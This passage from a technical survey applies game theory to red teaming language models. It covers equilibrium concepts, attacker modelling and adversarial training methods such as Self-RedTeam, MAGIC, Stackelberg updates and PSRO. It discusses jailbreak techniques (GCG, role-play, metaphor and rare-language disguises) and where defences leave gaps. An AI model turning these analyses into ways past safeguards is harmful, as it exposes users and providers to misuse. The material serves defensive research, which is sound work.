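With an error rate of 1%, the leader in Bagwell's example plays S 99% of the time and averages about 4.99, almost the full 5. Turocy finds that this kind of equilibrium exists whenever the follower's information is right at least three quarters of the time. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the reply to more players. Unless payoffs happen to tie, a game with small noise always has an equilibrium close to at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise.

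Players may not find a good equilibrium even when one exists. Schlag (2001) examines a wide range of learning processes in Bagwell's game. Almost all of them can end in the equilibrium where the leader has no advantage, and many can end only there.

Huck and Müller studied the question in an experiment with 142 students, who met a new partner in each round. The table shows how many leaders chose S.

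| Error rate | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None (5 rounds) | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% (5 rounds) | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% (5 rounds) | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% (10 rounds) | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

In Huck and Müller's experiment, most leaders learned with experience to commit despite the noise. Followers mostly trusted what they saw. In the noisy games, those who saw S answered with C in only 16 of 212 cases. The groups were small and the players weren't trying to harm each other, but the results suggest that Bagwell's equilibrium poorly predicts how experienced people play.

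The same reasoning applies to a provider that must choose between answering 29% of dual-use requests (strict) and answering all of them (lax). Suppose attackers see a report of its choice that is wrong 10% of the time. If they were certain that the provider was strict, they would dismiss a "lax" report as an error, and the provider could safely be lax. In the only equilibrium, the provider is lax about one time in 630, and attackers who see a "lax" report send the request about 48% of the time. The provider averages 0.186, compared with 0.203 if attackers saw its choice perfectly and 0 if they saw nothing, so this level of noise removes less than a tenth of the advantage of being observed.

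Costly observation may be a bigger problem than noisy observation. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's action leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as no observation at all. A follower who is sure of the leader's action has no reason to incur the cost of checking it, so the leader is free to do something else. As with Bagwell's result, there are exceptions. *The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment when the follower can choose the precision of a costly signal.

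Attackers have to spend time, money and accounts to measure how often a model answers a request. A provider that relies on deterrence therefore has a reason to make this rate easy to check, for instance by publishing audited figures.

### Attackers whose payoffs the defender misjudges

In the dual-use game, a provider that overestimates the value of the attackers' alternative can attract every attacker. A robust commitment is a policy that does acceptably well across the range of payoffs the attacker might have. Suppose the provider knows that the alternative is worth either 0.2 or 0.3. Answering just under 20% earns about 0.14 in both cases, while answering just under 30% earns about 0.21 if the alternative is worth 0.3 and −0.15 if it is worth 0.2. The lower rate therefore earns 0.07 less in the first case but 0.29 more in the second, so it has the better average if the probability that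 the alternative is worth 0.2 is above about 19%. Similarly, if attackers differ from each other, the provider should choose the lower rate when more than about 19% of them have the poorer alternative.

A provider that can't put probabilities on these values could instead maximise its worst-case payoff by answering just under the lowest value it considers possible. But if it can't rule out attackers with no alternative, following this rule means refusing everyone.

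Korzhyk and colleagues give another example of how worst-case planning can lower the defender's payoff. The defender can cover one of two targets. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 0 if that target is covered and −1 if not, and an attack on target 2 gives the defender −2 if covered and −3 if not. Covering target 2 guarantees the defender at least −2, the best possible guarantee. However, this attacker always gains more from attacking target 1, so the defender gets −1 by covering target 2 and would have got 0 by covering target 1.

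Nash equilibrium requires the attacker to know even more. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a Stackelberg attacker only needs to see the defender's policy, while an attacker who can't see it has to work it out from the defender's payoffs. In the Nash equilibrium of the dual-use game, 7/12 of attackers send the request because the provider loses 4 from a harmful answer and gains 1 from a helpful one. Real attackers are unlikely to know either payoff.

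A Bayesian game can represent the defender's uncertainty about the attacker by giving the attacker several possible types. But Korzhyk and colleagues report that the known exact algorithms for finding Stackelberg policies in such games are practical only for small security games, because they list every possible deployment of the defender's resources.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Under quantal response, a player chooses better options more often than worse ones but doesn't always choose the best. In the common logit version, a player choosing between two options picks the first with probability

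$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the first option's expected payoff minus the second's, and $\lambda$ measures precision. At $\lambda=0$ the player tosses a coin, and as $\lambda$ grows its behaviour approaches a best response. In a quantal response equilibrium, both players choose this way and each correctly anticipates how often the other will choose each option.

In *Bilateral Conflict*, Holt and Palfrey (2022) compared this concept with Nash equilibrium in a laboratory game. An attacker chose one of two attacks while a defender chose one of two defences, each suited to a different attack. The second attack always earned 4 against the right defence and 7 against the wrong one, while the experimenters varied the payoffs of the first. The defender lost whatever the attacker gained, but also received a fixed sum that kept defenders' earnings positive. The 96 students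 played in fixed pairs, with 20 rounds under each of two payoff settings.

| First attack's payoff (right / wrong defence) | Use of first attack in Nash equilibrium | In quantal response equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 8 | 33% | 36% | 33% |
| 3 / 6 | 50% | 41% | 49% |
| 6 / 12 | 33% | 59% | 59% and 63% |

The last row has two observed figures because half the students compared the 6/12 setting with 2/8 and the other half compared it with 3/6.

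Raising the first attack's payoffs from 2 and 8 to 6 and 12 makes it much more effective, but Nash equilibrium predicts that attackers won't use it more often. In equilibrium, attackers mix the two attacks so that the defender is indifferent between its defences, and that mix depends only on how much the right defence lowers each attack's payoff. It lowers the first attack's payoff by 6 in both settings and the second's by 3, so attackers should use the first $3/(3+6)=1/3$ of the time. In the experiment, attackers nearly doubled their use of the first attack when its payoffs rose.

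In Nash equilibrium, defenders would have responded to the change by cutting their use of the second defence from 56% to 11%, but they cut it only from 41% to 19%. This made the first attack more profitable than the second, so the attackers behaved sensibly given the defenders they faced.

Holt and Palfrey chose $\lambda=0.7$ to fit these data, so some of the close match is unsurprising. But whatever the value of $\lambda$, quantal response equilibrium predicts that the attacker will use the first attack more often when both of its payoffs rise by the same amount. Nash equilibrium did come closer to the data in the 3/6 setting.

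A developer who tries to infer attackers' goals from their behaviour can get different answers depending on the solution concept. Holt and Palfrey used their data to estimate the second attack's payoffs as if those payoffs were unknown. Quantal response gave 7.1 and 3.7, statistically consistent with the true values of 7 and 4, while Nash equilibrium gave 7.6 and 3.1, which differed significantly from them.

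Evidence from real conflicts is harder to interpret. Holt and Palfrey describe a 2022 study by Blair, Christensen and Gibilisco of rebel attacks on oil infrastructure in Africa. If a refinery is worth $\theta$ times as much as a pipeline site to both sides, then in Nash equilibrium rebels choosing between the two attack the refinery with probability $1/(1+\theta)$, because the government is more likely to defend it. The rebels did concentrate on less critical pipelines. But nobody knows the real payoffs, so the study can't show whether Nash or quantal response equilibrium explains the attacks better.

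### Should a defender exploit those mistakes?

In the 6/12 setting, a defender using the Nash defence loses an average of 6.67 whatever the attacker does. If attackers use the first attack 59% of the time, a defender who always defends against that attack loses only 6.41. But if attackers noticed, they would switch to the second attack and the defender would lose 7. So the defender can gain 0.26 by exploiting the attackers' habits, at the risk of losing 0.33 if they adapt.

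Korzhyk and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which James Pita and colleagues tested defences designed for imperfect human attackers. Participants chose targets after limited observation of the defence. The most successful defence allowed for "anchoring bias", a tendency to stay close to an initial guess about the defender's probabilities. In the dual-use game, suppose attackers start from a guess of 50% and give it a weight of 20%. If the provider answers a share $a$ of requests, attackers will believe the share is $0.1+0.8a$. To keep this belief below 30%, the provider has to answer less than 25% of requests.

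Holt and Palfrey also summarise a 2013 study by Yang and colleagues, who planned how to place three patrols among eight gates at Los Angeles International Airport. One defence was a best response to a quantal-response attacker with $\lambda=0.76$, a value from an earlier study. When 40 paid online participants played the attacker, this defence prevented more successful attacks than the other defences in most cases.

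The precision $\lambda$ depends on the units of payoff, so a developer can't reuse a value from one game in another without adjusting for those units. It may also depend on the stakes, the attacker's experience and how many attempts the attacker gets. The similarity between 0.76 and Holt and Palfrey's 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that people have a typical precision.

An attacker's mistakes can't hurt a defender that plays its equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game, but they can in the dual-use game, because an attacker who mistakenly sends the request loses little and may still do harm. Suppose $\lambda=10$, so that an attacker who would gain 0.1 by sending the request does so 73% of the time. A provider that answers 29% of requests still attracts almost half of the attackers and earns about 0.038. It does best by answering about 19%, which earns about 0.076. A small error in the provider's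 policy matters much less with these attackers, because their number rises gradually with the answer rate instead of jumping at a threshold.

An automated attacker that tests thousands of prompts may come closer to best responding than a student or an online participant does. But it can have systematic gaps, such as never trying a particular language, that a single precision parameter doesn't represent.

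### Forecasting attackers without solving for equilibrium

Equilibrium concepts usually assume common knowledge, meaning that both sides know the game, know that the other knows it, and so on. David Ríos Insua and colleagues developed adversarial risk analysis, which drops this assumption. The defender treats the attacker's goals as uncertain, uses that uncertainty to forecast what the attacker will do, and chooses the policy with the best expected payoff.

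In the dual-use game, let $v$ be the value of an attacker's alternative. If attackers can see the answering rate $a$, those with $v<a$ will send the request. The provider therefore forecasts the share who will send it as $\hat s(a)=P(v<a)$ and maximises

$$a\,\big[0.7-1.2\,\hat s(a)\big].$$

Suppose the provider thinks $v$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. For answering rates in this range, $\hat s(a)=(a-0.1)/0.4$, and the provider's expected payoff is $a(1-3a)$. The provider does best by answering one in six requests, which earns about 0.083. If it used only the average value of $v$, 0.3, and answered just under 30% of requests, it would earn only about 0.03.

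A Bayesian Stackelberg game with the same probabilities gives the same answer as adversarial risk analysis. The two approaches differ when attackers can't see the provider's answering rate. The provider then has to forecast what attackers expect it to do, which depends on what they think it expects of them. A Bayesian game handles this by assuming that both sides share the same probabilities and solving for an equilibrium. In adversarial risk analysis, the provider stops this chain of forecasts at some step by putting a probability distribution directly on what attackers believe.

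For example, the provider might forecast that 40% of attackers will send the request regardless of its policy. It should then answer everyone, for an expected payoff of $0.7-1.2\times 0.4=0.22$. If the forecast is above 7/12, it should refuse everyone. It has no reason to randomise in either case, because it treats the attackers' behaviour as fixed. If attackers learn that it answers everyone, they will all send the request and the provider's payoff will fall to −0.5. The forecast may be good when the provider makes it but become wrong because the provider acts on it.

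One fair objection is that the probabilities may be little more than guesses, because nobody has good data on attackers' goals. But an equilibrium analysis that sets the alternative at exactly 0.3 also relies on a guess, and it allows for no other value. The objection is stronger in zero-sum games, where an equilibrium policy guarantees a payoff that doesn't depend on any forecast.

### Conjectural equilibria for language models

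*LLM-Stackelberg Games* relaxes common knowledge in a different way, for players that act through language models. In its main example, the attacker leads by sending a phishing email, and the recipient either clicks the malicious link in it or ignores the email. Each player chooses instructions for its own model. Given instructions $x$, the attacker's model produces message $m$ with probability $\gamma_A(m\mid x)$, but the attacker doesn't know how the recipient's model will respond.

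The attacker instead chooses a conjecture $\xi$ from a family of possible recipients, such as one who reacts to deadlines or one who distrusts unfamiliar links. Let $\tilde\mu^{\xi}(d\mid m)$ be the conjectured probability of response $d$ to message $m$, and let $\sigma_D^*$ be the recipient's actual behaviour. A conjectural equilibrium requires both

$$x^*\in\arg\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\gamma_A(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\tilde\mu^{\xi^*}(\cdot\mid m)}\,[u_A(m,d)]$$

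and

$$\xi^*\in\arg\min_\xi\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\gamma_A(\cdot\mid x^*)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde\mu^{\xi}(\cdot\mid m)\,\|\,\sigma_D^*(\cdot\mid m)\big).$$

The first condition requires the attacker's instructions to be optimal given its conjecture. The second requires the conjecture to be the closest available match to the recipient's behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. In the paper's example, the attacker sends its preferred email 94% of the time and the recipient clicks 27% of the time, for a success rate of about 25%. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of real models.

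Unlike adversarial risk analysis, a conjectural equilibrium requires a player's beliefs to fit observed behaviour. However, the player acts only on the best-fitting model. In the dual-use game, the provider lost more than half of its available payoff by acting on a single estimate of $v$. A defender could combine the two approaches by keeping several conjectures about attackers and updating the probability of each as it sees new attacks.

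The second condition also has a gap, because it checks the conjecture against the recipient's behaviour only on messages the attacker sends. Suppose an attacker sends only emails about deadlines and correctly expects 27% of recipients to click. It believes fake invoices would succeed 10% of the time, but the true rate is 60%. If its family of conjectures lets these two beliefs vary separately, the attacker is in a conjectural equilibrium and never discovers its mistake. It wouldn't be in a Nash equilibrium, because invoices are the better response to the recipient's actual policy. A developer who used this attacker as a test would measure a success rate of 27% and miss the greater weakness to fake invoices.

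## How does a solution concept become a training procedure?

Nash, subgame-perfect and Stackelberg equilibrium are conditions on finished policies. A developer who wants a model to meet one of them needs a procedure that starts from existing weights and changes them step by step. In red teaming, this is usually reinforcement learning, in which a model samples outputs, a judge scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The procedures differ mainly in which side changes at each step and what that side treats as fixed.

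| Procedure | What happens at each step | Concept it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous self-play | Both sides take a small step at once | Nash |
| Alternating updates | One side improves against a frozen opponent, then they swap | Nash or subgame-perfect |
| Leader updates | The leader allows for how the follower will adapt | Stackelberg |
| Growing populations | Each side adds a best response to a pool of policies | Nash over the pools |

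### Simultaneous self-play with shared weights

In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender. At each step, Liu and colleagues freeze a copy of the model, which writes attacks and answers them. They then score these exchanges and update the model's weights using the attacks and answers together.

The size of each update depends on an output's advantage, which is roughly its reward minus the average. Liu and colleagues compute this average separately for each role and found this critical. Suppose the defender wins 90% of rounds and rewards are ±1. With a shared average of 0, a routine failed attack has an advantage of −1 and a rare successful one has +1. With the attacker's own average of −0.8, the failed attack has an advantage of only −0.2 and the successful one has +1.8, so the update gives more weight to the rare success.

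Sharing weights between the attacker and the defender saves memory, but it changes where training can stop. Training updates the weights in the direction $g_A+g_D$, where $g_A$ and $g_D$ are the updates that the attacker's and the defender's rewards would each produce alone. It can therefore stop where the two cancel out, even though each role could still improve if it had its own weights. Wen and colleagues object to shared weights because of this conflict.

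Separate models can still fail to converge. In the hidden-purpose game, where the defender can't see whether a request is harmful, let $x$ be the defender's probability of refusing minus ½, and $y$ the attacker's probability of choosing the harmful purpose minus ½. The defender's payoff is $4xy$, and the equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. If both sides take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

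$$x\leftarrow x+4\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-4\eta x,$$

and each step multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1+16\eta^2$. The two policies spiral outwards. With $\eta=0.025$, their distance from equilibrium doubles about every 139 steps, until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it.

### Alternating updates against a frozen opponent

MAGIC trains the defender for 15 steps against a frozen attacker, then the attacker for 15 steps against a frozen defender, and so on. During the defender's turn, the attacker writes one prompt per seed and the defender gives four responses to it. The update compares each response with the average of its group. During the attacker's turn, the attacker writes four prompts per seed and the defender answers each one once.

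The defender learns little about rare failures from this method. If all four responses earn the same reward, none of them has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that group. If the defender gives an unsafe response to a prompt 1% of the time and its safe responses all earn the same reward, only about 4% of groups will contain both safe and unsafe responses.

Alternating training can also cycle if each side trains to a best response, as it does in the hidden-purpose game. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the attacker starts with rock, so the defender learns paper. The attacker then learns scissors, the defender rock, the attacker paper, the defender scissors, and the attacker rock again. Each defender loses every round to the next attacker, but a developer who tested it just after its training, against the attacker it trained on, would see it win every round.

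Over the full cycle, though, each side plays each action a third of the time, which is the equilibrium mixture. In fictitious play, each side best-responds to its opponent's average past behaviour instead of the opponent's latest policy. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions. The average over training can therefore be close to an equilibrium even if no single checkpoint (a saved version of the model) is.

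In MAGIC's formal game, this cycle couldn't occur if the defender learned a best reply to every prompt, because those replies don't depend on the attacker. The attacker would find the prompt that works best for it, and training would be finished. Real training can cycle if learning one reply disturbs another. A defender that learns to resist role-play might forget how to handle translated requests, so the attacker would switch to translation and later back to role-play. Wen and colleagues report that their game gradually stabilised, but it could also look stable if the attacker had stopped finding new weaknesses.

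### Leader updates that allow for the follower's response

An ordinary gradient measures how the defender's payoff would change if its weights moved and the attacker's stayed the same. A Stackelberg leader needs to know what happens after the attacker adapts. Fiez and colleagues proposed an update for this in 2020, which *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) applies to a learner facing an adversary. Let $\theta$ and $\psi$ be the leader's and follower's weights, $f_L$ and $f_F$ their payoffs, and $r^*(\theta)$ the follower's best response. The leader follows the total derivative

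$$\frac{d f_L(\theta,r^*(\theta))}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f_L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{d r^*(\theta)}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f_L}{\partial\psi},$$

where

$$\frac{d r^*(\theta)}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial^2 f_F}{\partial\theta\,\partial\psi}\left(-\frac{\partial^2 f_F}{\partial\psi^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

The extra term in the first equation is the leader's effect on its own objective through the follower's response. The second equation comes from the follower's optimum, where $\partial f_F/\partial\psi=0$. When $\theta$ changes, $\psi$ must change just enough to keep this derivative at zero.

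For example, suppose a filter blocks a share $\theta$ of attacks and the attacker puts in effort $\psi$. Attacks that get through raise the attacker's payoff by $\psi(1-\theta)$ and reduce the provider's by the same amount. Effort reduces the attacker's payoff by $\psi^2/2$, and customers annoyed by the filter reduce the provider's by $\theta^2$. The attacker's best response is $\psi=1-\theta$, so $dr^*/d\theta=-1$.

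The ordinary gradient for the provider is $\psi-2\theta$, and training on it settles at $\theta=\tfrac13$, the Nash equilibrium. The total derivative is $(\psi-2\theta)+(1-\theta)$, which is zero at $\theta=\tfrac12$. The provider's payoff rises from about −0.56 to −0.50 because a stricter filter also discourages the attacker.

The method requires the follower to stay close to its best response, so *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) has the leader learn more slowly than the follower. This is consistent with Zrnic and colleagues' finding that the slower side leads.

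It also requires the inverse of the follower's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For an attacker with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so any practical method has to approximate the inverse. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) stabilises the inverse by adding a constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal. At $\lambda=0$ the leader uses the full Stackelberg update, and as $\lambda$ grows the update approaches the ordinary gradient. In the filter example, $\lambda=1$ gives $\theta=\tfrac37$, between the two equilibria.

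Attackers may not adapt smoothly, which is a harder problem for red teaming. In the dual-use request game, all attackers stay away until the provider answers more than 30% of requests, and then they all arrive. Just below 30%, a tiny change doesn't affect their behaviour, so the extra term is zero and following the total derivative leads the provider to answer more. Once the provider passes the threshold, attackers arrive and the derivative changes sign. Training therefore hovers around the threshold, where a small error does the most harm. The method should work better if attackers respond gradually, as they do under quantal response.

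In a zero-sum game, the leader doesn't need the Hessian. At the attacker's best response, a small change in $\psi$ has no first-order effect on the attacker's payoff or on the defender's, which is its negative, so the extra term is zero. The defender can therefore lead by taking ordinary gradient steps, provided that the attacker fully best-responds before each one.

### Small steps against a best-responding attacker

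Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, simulate a defender of this kind. Their attacker has an intent $i$ and hides it with a combination $s$ of skills, such as role-play, metaphor or a rarely used language. The defender has a limited budget $c$ of effort to divide among pairs of intents and combinations. In the simplest version, the effort $r_{i,s}$ on a pair is the probability of stopping that attack. For each intent, a best-responding attacker uses the combination with the weakest defence, so the defender's aim is to maximise

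$$F(r)=\sum_i p(i)\,\min_s r_{i,s}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{i,s}r_{i,s}=c,$$

where $p(i)$ combines how common an intent is with how much the attacker values it.

$F$ has no derivative where two combinations tie for weakest, so the defender uses a subgradient, a substitute that still gives a usable direction. At each step, the defender finds the weakest combinations for each intent and adds effort to them in proportion to $p(i)$, split equally between ties. It then adjusts the whole allocation to fit the budget. The step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{t+1}$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far.

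The defender avoids a cycle by taking small, shrinking steps. Suppose there is one intent, two skills and a budget of 1. If the defender moves its whole budget to the skill the attacker last used, the attacker switches to the other skill and succeeds every time. If the defender instead shifts its budget in small, shrinking steps, it settles at half on each skill and stops half the attacks. This works because $F$ is concave, so the defender can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the global one. When the defender is a neural network, the objective is not guaranteed to be concave in the weights, so training could get stuck.

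Wu and colleagues ran their simulation for 12,000 steps with six intents, 30 combinations and a budget of 10, and report that it approached the equilibrium they had derived:

$$J^*=1-\frac{c}{n}\,\max_i p(i),$$

where $J^*$ is the attacker's success rate and $n$ is the number of combinations. The equilibrium defence is bleak. It spends everything on the intent with the highest weight, stops a third of those attacks, and ignores the other five intents. If all six have equal weight, the attacker succeeds about 94% of the time. Adding skills makes matters worse, since ten skills give 45 pairs and 120 triples.

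However, this result assumes that learning to stop one combination doesn't help against any other. The full model allows effort to transfer between combinations, which can change the conclusion. If half of the effort on each combination also counted towards every other combination, fully protecting one intent would take a budget of about 1.9, so a budget of 10 would fully protect five of the six. It would therefore be useful to measure how well safety training generalises from one disguise to another.

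Wu and colleagues also propose misleading the attacker with harmless answers that look like successes. The attacker then concentrates on a false weak point, which the defender can protect with little effort. In theory, this removes the advantage of having many combinations, but only because the attacker best-responds to a false picture of the defence. An attacker who can check whether an answer is useful would discover the trick and attack elsewhere.

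### Growing populations of policies

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) avoid cycles by keeping old policies. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, describe a loop of three steps:

1. Estimate the payoff of every attacker policy in the current pool against every defender policy.
2. Solve the resulting payoff table for a mixed Nash equilibrium.
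3. Train a best response to each side's equilibrium mixture and add it to the other side's pool.

The loop stops when neither side's new policy improves on its current mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both pools start with only rock. Both sides add paper, and in the equilibrium of the enlarged table both play paper. Both then add scissors, and the equilibrium becomes playing each move one third of the time. No best response can beat that mixture, so the loop ends, whereas alternating updates would have kept cycling through the three moves.

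Filling in the payoff table usually takes the most computation. With 20 policies on each side, the table has 400 entries, and adding one policy to each side creates another 41. Each entry requires many simulated attacks. Lanier and colleagues simulate only some of the entries and predict the rest with a model trained on all earlier results. To choose an entry to simulate, they multiply the weight that the estimated equilibrium gives to its two policies by the model's uncertainty about the payoff. They also pick some entries at random, because the model's uncertainty estimates can't reliably identify its errors on untested policies.

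They prove that an error in an entry matters only in proportion to how often the opponent plays that entry's policy at equilibrium. Suppose each side's equilibrium uses 3 of its 20 policies. Once the developers have simulated every policy against the opponent's three, errors in the other entries can't affect either side's incentive to deviate. This takes $20\times3+20\times3-3\times3=111$ simulated entries instead of 400. One of their test games is a network of language-model agents that an attacker can subvert by planting instructions in the text the agents read.

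Lanier and colleagues measure the quality of a solution by its exploitability, the most that either side could gain by switching policies. They write that no attacker strategy can exploit the defender's equilibrium strategy by more than this amount. This is true in zero-sum games, but it can fail in their general-sum games because the attacker's gain and the defender's loss can differ. The company choosing between a fraud filter and a filter against a graver harm was at an exact Nash equilibrium, where exploitability is zero, but an attacker who cared only about the graver harm could still make it lose far more.

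The loop also depends on the quality of its best-response training. If reinforcement learning never produces an attacker that uses fake invoices, PSRO can stop while the defender is still vulnerable to them. PSRO also outputs a mixture of policies, so a provider would have to keep several models and choose between them at random. An attacker who can resend a prompt would eventually reach the model that handles it worst.

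### Prompts that never come up in training

None of these procedures directly enforces subgame perfection. In reinforcement learning, the defender's average update, leaving out normalisation and other adjustments, has the direction

$$\sum_x \pi_A(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r_D(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_D(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

The attacker's probability $\pi_A(x)$ weights each prompt, so prompts the attacker never uses drop out, as they do in the condition for Nash equilibrium. Wen and colleagues say the defender's turn pushes it towards a best response on each prompt, but the update applies only to prompts that their attacker generates. The safety theorem for MAGIC also assumes best responses on all other prompts.

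In principle, a language model that samples its text gives every possible prompt some probability, so no prompt is strictly unused, but a training run is unlikely to include the rarest ones. A run of 200 steps with 64 prompts each includes at most 12,800 prompts. If the attacker sends a particular prompt one time in a billion, the chance that it appears at all in that run is about 1 in 78,000.

The defender's behaviour on the missing prompts depends on how its training generalises. Practice on one harmful request may teach it to refuse similar ones, but may also make it refuse harmless requests or worsen replies that were already good. Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by sending half of their seeds to the defender without rewriting them, so it always practises on some plain harmful and benign requests. It may still get no practice against attack styles that the attacker has abandoned.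 Keeping old attackers in a pool, as PSRO does, would help with those styles but not with ones that no attacker has tried.

### The effect of a reference model

Developers often penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version they started with. This helps to preserve its fluency and general abilities. For a given prompt, the defender then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

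where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum has the same form as in AdvGame:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see this, substitute the formula into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is best when $\pi=\pi^*$.

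The exponential is never zero, so any unsafe answer that the reference model could give keeps some probability. If safe answers earn +1, unsafe ones earn −1, and the reference model is unsafe a share $u$ of the time, the optimal defender is unsafe with probability

$$\frac{u}{u+(1-u)\,e^{2/\beta}}.$$

| Unsafe share in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.5% | 0.8% | about 1 in a billion |
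| 99.9% | 99.3% | 94.8% | about 2 in a million |

At $\beta=1$, an attacker who sends the prompt ten times to the first-row defender has about a 43% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. The second row represents a very effective jailbreak. A moderate penalty can look harmless on average and still leave the defender with almost no protection against the prompts that matter most.

The guarantee that every response in the defender's support is safe therefore fails for any $\beta$ above zero if the reference model gives unsafe answers any probability. But this probably explains few of current systems' failures. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, at which the theoretically optimal defender almost never answers unsafely, and MAGIC sets it to 0. Their defenders' remaining mistakes are more likely to come from training that hasn't reached the optimum, or from a judge that scores some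 answers wrongly.

Even at $\beta=0$, a network that samples from its usual output probabilities gives every response a nonzero probability. Wen and colleagues sample responses in training but use greedy decoding in their safety tests, so those tests don't measure how often a deployed model that samples would produce unsafe answers.

The penalty also limits how much the defender can exploit the judge's mistakes, a benefit that the safety calculation leaves out. Suppose the judge mistakenly gives +1 to a strange kind of answer. With the 30% reference model, safe answers make up 70% of its output and also earn +1, so the optimal defender gives the strange answer at most $1/0.7\approx1.4$ times as often as the reference model did. Without a penalty, a defender that always gave the strange answer would score as well as one that gave good answers.

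A strong penalty can also stop cycles. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of ±1 and a reference that plays each action equally often, alternating best responses to the penalised objective converge to the equilibrium at $\beta=1$ but usually keep cycling at $\beta=0.1$. In these examples, a penalty strong enough to make training converge also leaves a noticeable share of unsafe answers.

### When the attacker's training objective is the wrong one

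Adversarial training of image classifiers usually treats attacker and defender as players in a zero-sum game over one loss function. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is a mistake. Developers want to minimise classification error, but it jumps between 0 and 1 and so provides no useful gradient for training. Developers therefore minimise a smooth surrogate such as cross-entropy, which is high when the classifier gives the right label a low probability.

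Replacing the error with cross-entropy is reasonable for the defender. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is never below the error, so lowering it limits the error. The same reasoning fails for the attacker, because raising an upper bound on the error doesn't necessarily raise the error itself.

A classifier with three labels is enough to show the problem. Suppose an attacker can alter an image in two ways.

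| Alteration | Right label | Second label | Third label | Cross-entropy | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 33% | 33% | 1.08 | Right |
| B | 45% | 54% | 1% | 0.80 | Wrong |

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy chooses A, which doesn't fool the classifier. The defender then trains on A as though it were the worst case, and never trains on B. Robey and colleagues conclude that the usual surrogate removes every guarantee about the trained classifier's robustness.

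Their remedy gives each side its own objective. The attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong label beats the right one, and the defender minimises cross-entropy $\ell$ on the resulting image. If $f_\theta(x)_j$ is the classifier's score for label $j$, $y$ is the right label, and $\eta$ is a change from the allowed set $\Delta$, the defender solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\eta^*),y)\big]$$

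subject to

$$\eta^*\in\arg\max_{\eta\in\Delta}\;\max_{j\ne y}\big[f_\theta(x+\eta)_j-f_\theta(x+\eta)_y\big].$$

This is a bilevel problem with the defender as leader, as in Brückner and Scheffer's spam filter. Brückner and Scheffer drop the zero-sum assumption because their spammers want something other than the filter's failure. Robey and colleagues' attacker still wants only to cause errors, but they drop the assumption because neither side can train directly on the error rate, so the two sides need different training objectives.

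Robey and colleagues report that their algorithm matches and sometimes beats the best existing attacks. The classifiers it trains are about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. Its main practical gain is that it avoids robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new images falls as training continues. The work appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2024 and became a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which calls the algorithm BETA and emphasises that it needs no heuristics.

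The argument applies to only some kinds of red teaming. Reinforcement learning can use a judge's yes-or-no verdict directly, because it needs scores for sampled outputs, not the verdict's derivative. MAGIC and Self-RedTeam therefore don't need a smooth surrogate, although the judge is still a stand-in for real harm.

GCG, a gradient-based attack that Wen and colleagues use to test their defender, searches for a string of text that makes the model likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is how to do it". But a model can begin that way and then say nothing dangerous, or begin differently and give full instructions. A defender trained only against GCG could therefore learn to avoid the opening phrase but still be willing to provide the harmful content.

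## What have attackers and defenders learned in experiments?

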